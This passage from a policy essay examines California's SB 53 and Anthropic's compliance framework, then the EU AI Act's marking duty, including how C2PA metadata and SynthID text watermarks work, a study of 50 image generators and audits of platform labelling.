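The clearest known change is at Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and outside the law, and in February 2026 it removed the policy's unconditional promise to pause.

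### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic's two documents are what a critic of SB 53 would expect. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said the company's old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A legal penalty would add to that pressure.

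Supporters can answer that developers used to face only some criticism for breaking a promise, whereas in California doing so can now be an offence. Even a thin framework therefore gives the state something to enforce. Gallagher also reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that prescribing so little may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards.

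Ball is probably right that legislators shouldn't write the standards, and Gallagher largely agrees with him. But that doesn't mean companies have to write them. In the United States, an independent board writes accounting rules under the supervision of the financial regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would develop the methods.

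Independent experts wrote the EU code, which lists what every signatory's safety framework must contain, including levels of risk, the safeguards for each level and the people responsible. Companies still choose where to set the levels, but they have to justify their choice to a regulator that can test the model.

The reply about enforceable promises is therefore convincing only where the law also sets a minimum for what companies must promise. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it followed its framework. But audits won't improve a weak framework. As Gallagher points out, an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass it, because the framework requires so little.

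Federal law may override the state laws before they are revised. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state laws on AI, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

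## Marking AI-generated images, audio and text

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to mark the images, audio, video and text that their AI systems generate, so that software can recognise the material as artificial. Outsiders can partly check compliance by generating an image, saving it and looking for a mark. But a mark informs people only if it survives when someone posts the image online and the website or app shows them the mark.

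Two methods are in wide use. One attaches a signed record to the file, and the other hides a statistical pattern in the content.

### Signed provenance data

Provenance data describes where a file came from. The main standard for it is the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The coalition's records, often called Content Credentials, work like this:

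1. When an AI system generates an image, it writes a record stating that AI made it. The record can also name the company, the tool and the time.
2. The system calculates a hash of the image, which changes if anyone alters the image, and adds the hash to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a private key and attaches it to the file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If someone has changed the image or the record, the check fails.

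A valid record shows who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but it doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. The record is also easy to lose, because social media platforms often strip such data from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). Software that reads these records can't distinguish an AI image that has lost its record from a photograph that never had one, so a missing record is not evidence that an image is real.

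### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so stripping the file's metadata doesn't remove it. Google's watermarking system, SynthID, works on text, photos, audio and video, according to United Nations University. In an image, it changes the pixels slightly, in a way that people can't see but a detector can recognise.

Plain text has no pixels, so the pattern has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic is using a version of SynthID's text method for its Claude models, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reported. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several plausible choices for the next one. A simplified version of the method has four steps:

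1. The model draws two candidates for the next token, at its usual odds.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each possible token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The model writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.
4. To check a text, a detector with the same key recalculates the scores and averages them.

Text by a person who doesn't know the key has an average score of about 0.5. When the model's two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If the candidates differ in a share d of the draws, the expected average is 0.5 + 0.25d. SynthID's text method runs several rounds of these contests for each token, which strengthens the pattern.

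These invented examples show why the length and type of text matter:

| Text | Expected average if watermarked | Chance that unmarked text scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, candidates differ in 40% of draws | 0.60 | About 10% |
| 200 tokens, candidates differ in 40% of draws | 0.60 | About 0.3% |
| 200 tokens, candidates differ in 10% of draws | 0.525 | About 26% |

The last row resembles factual text or computer code, where often only one continuation is correct. Anthropic has acknowledged that its watermark is weaker in such text, according to a summary by the news site baeke.info (2026). A complete rewrite removes the watermark, but light editing probably doesn't. A detector also can't tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, or confirm that a person wrote it.

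In the simplified method, influencing a model's choice of words doesn't make its writing worse on average, because the scores have nothing to do with meaning and both candidates came from the model's ordinary draws. Some critics argued that quality must suffer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, said it suffers only in very short texts.

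### What "technically feasible" leaves open

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, "the costs of implementation" and "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

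Under this wording, providers still need a mark, and the qualifier limits only how well it has to work. Tools that only assist with editing, or don't substantially change what the user supplied, are exempt. The article doesn't specify how often a detector may be wrong, how much editing a mark should survive, or whether an expense that is trivial for Google excuses a two-person company. The wording has the same weakness as "where possible" in internet standards.

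A voluntary code published in June 2026 answers some of these questions. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, write "will" for measures that signatories need to carry out to comply with the law, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Under the mandatory measures, a signatory will:

- put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio, video and text files that can hold metadata;
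- watermark plain text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words;
- offer a free detector for each kind of mark it uses.

The code requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata.

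Signatories may use a different method if they can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. An outsider can therefore check more easily whether a mark is present than whether it is robust enough.

Feasibility also shaped what the drafters made optional. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks, was mandatory in the first draft and is optional in the final code, according to The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that forensic detection isn't yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The code also made it optional to offer users a button that adds a visible label, but feasibility can't explain that choice, because such a button is technically simple.

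### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the EU market on or after that date. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (Fishley, 2026) notes an earlier proposal to delay the duty until 2 February 2027. The code still uses that date as the deadline for signatories to help people find the right detector for a piece of content. Companies that break the marking rules face the same maximum fines as developers of general-purpose models.

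By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models a year earlier. According to the Commission, signing gives companies a practical advantage because those that don't sign have to convince individual national authorities that their methods are adequate.

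The law seems to have changed at least one large developer's products. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it and several other major providers are introducing text watermarks to comply with the Act. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide, not only in the EU. Google's use of SynthID is weaker evidence of the law's effect, since Google was already using it in images before the duty applied.

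### Fifty image generators

More than a year before marking became compulsory, Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether 50 widely used image generators marked their output as AI-generated. They chose the generators from search results, Apple's App Store and the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the available detectors, and read each company's documentation and any public code.

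They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%):

| Type of system | Systems tested | Some machine-readable mark | Mark on only some images | Visible label that users can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model and website | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App built on another company's model, which it names | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Model or demonstration on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
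| Other companies' models under the app's own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

Only 14 systems (28%) marked their images consistently. Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used a watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Most would therefore not have met the code's current requirement for two layers of marking.

These figures may be too low. Rijsbosch and colleagues could test for a watermark only if they had a detector for it, and they had detectors for just two kinds. Meta said it watermarked its images but did not share a detector. Some websites also had no download button, so saving the image another way may have removed its metadata. The figures may also be too high, because a system could count as marked if its documentation said so, which is claimed adoption.

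The code's rule on free detectors should make such claims easier to check. Rijsbosch and colleagues have also published their tools and images, so other researchers can repeat the test now that the duty applies.

### Small firms and open models

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large developers have their own reasons to mark images, because marks help them keep artificial images out of their training data, where they can make new models worse, and off the social networks that some of them own. A small app that rents a model gains neither benefit. Its customers often want images that don't look artificial, and three of the apps in the study put visible labels only on images from their free versions, so that people would pay to avoid the labels.

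Many small firms relied on models from the same few developers, mainly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both supplied watermarking software with some of their models, yet most systems built on those models produced images without a detectable watermark. Building the watermark into the model is probably the easiest fix, because every app using the model would then mark its images by default.

The AI Act does not require this. Article 50(2) applies to finished systems such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them, so a small firm can have the duty when the developer of the model it uses does not. The code only "encourages" model developers to add watermarks. Black Forest Labs has signed it, but the Commission's list of signatories did not include Stability AI or any of the 15 firms in the study that sold other companies' models under their own brands. Those firms still have to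 obey the law, but most are based outside the EU, which may make enforcement harder.

Small firms can use another company's marks and detector, as long as they remain responsible for the result. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge heavy users of an expensive detector, but not regulators, journalists or researchers.

Open-weight models are harder to mark reliably than closed ones. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can watermark everything the model generates. People who download an open-weight model may run it without the separate program that adds the watermark. A watermark built into the model itself would be harder to remove, but a determined person could still do it. The Act does not exempt open-source systems from marking, but the code lets their developers advise users not to tamper with metadata, while other signatories must prohibit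 it.

### Marks that never reach the viewer

Companies that make AI generators pay to add marks, and platforms pay to read and display them. Platforms may also lose business. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cited evidence to Politico that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. The main beneficiaries are viewers and people whom deepfakes impersonate. They pay neither company for the protection, so much of the benefit is an externality in the adoption rule's terms.

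Each company's work also has little effect unless the others act too. Suppose generators mark 90% of AI images and platforms display 30% of those marks. Viewers then see a label on 27% of AI images. Marking every image would raise this only to 30%, while displaying every mark would raise it to 90%. DANE, a website protection, had a similar problem because few browsers supported it.

In May 2024, TikTok said it would automatically label AI content from other companies' tools that carried Content Credentials, Fortune (2024) reported. The publication Indicator tested such promises in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

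Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a later audit of more than 200 items on the same platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved, which shows that better labelling was feasible. Some of the remaining failures began with the generators. Meta did not appear to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI website, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

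Even a platform that reads the data may not display it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes used the data internally without showing it to users. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and it put the notice in the description.

Outsiders also found gaps in OpenAI's marking of videos from Sora, its video generator. OpenAI had claimed that all Sora videos carried C2PA data. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a LessWrong forum post by a self-described non-expert, found the data only in videos downloaded without a visible watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that whether a video had the data depended on how a person saved it.

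Viewers who ask a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated may get a wrong answer. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on false Sora videos. In 2.5% of tests, ChatGPT disclosed that it couldn't detect AI-generated content. Gemini did so in 10% and Grok in 13%. The chatbots more often said confidently, and wrongly, that a video was not AI-generated.

Companies' own detectors are more reliable for the marks they cover, but each covers only some marks. TikTok's, for example, recognises only content from tools made by its owner, ByteDance, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing a watermark. Google says it is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on the use of its SynthID watermark (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

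The code's provisions are weakest for platforms. Signatories that run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata, and the law's marking duty applies to generators rather than platforms. China, by contrast, has required platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025. Without a similar rule or more pressure from users, European platforms could keep discarding the marks that generators must now add.

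### Should the law require a mark that can fail?

Supporters of a requirement can point to the record of voluntary promises. David Evan Harris, who helped to write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that its audit showed such promises "cannot be taken seriously". Most people who share an AI image probably don't try to remove its marks, so even a weak mark can inform many viewers. The same reasoning led the IETF to accept encryption that stops eavesdroppers but not every attacker. A requirement also gives platforms more marked content to read, and so more reason to display labels.

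The best argument against a requirement is that unmarked fakes may become more convincing. If viewers learn to expect a label on AI images, they may trust a deepfake whose maker removed the marks or used a tool that doesn't add them. Google and Meta signed the code but also warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse people. Honest small firms would bear the cost of marking, while people who set out to deceive would avoid it.

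Ball (2026) raises a different objection in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, that a company can comply fully while a person who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing. The code lets signatories restrict their detectors for plain text to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. That leaves most readers unable to check a text, but it limits the damage from false results. If a university used a detector with the 0.3% error rate in the earlier example to test 10,000 essays that students wrote without AI, it would wrongly flag about 30 of them. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of these essays but miss more watermarked text.

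The objection that marking leads to false accusations is strong for text but much weaker for signed metadata, because a valid signature almost never appears by accident. For images and video, supporters of marking have the better case, provided that platforms display the marks and nobody treats a missing mark as proof that the content is real. A detector that finds nothing should therefore report "no mark found" rather than "not AI-generated".
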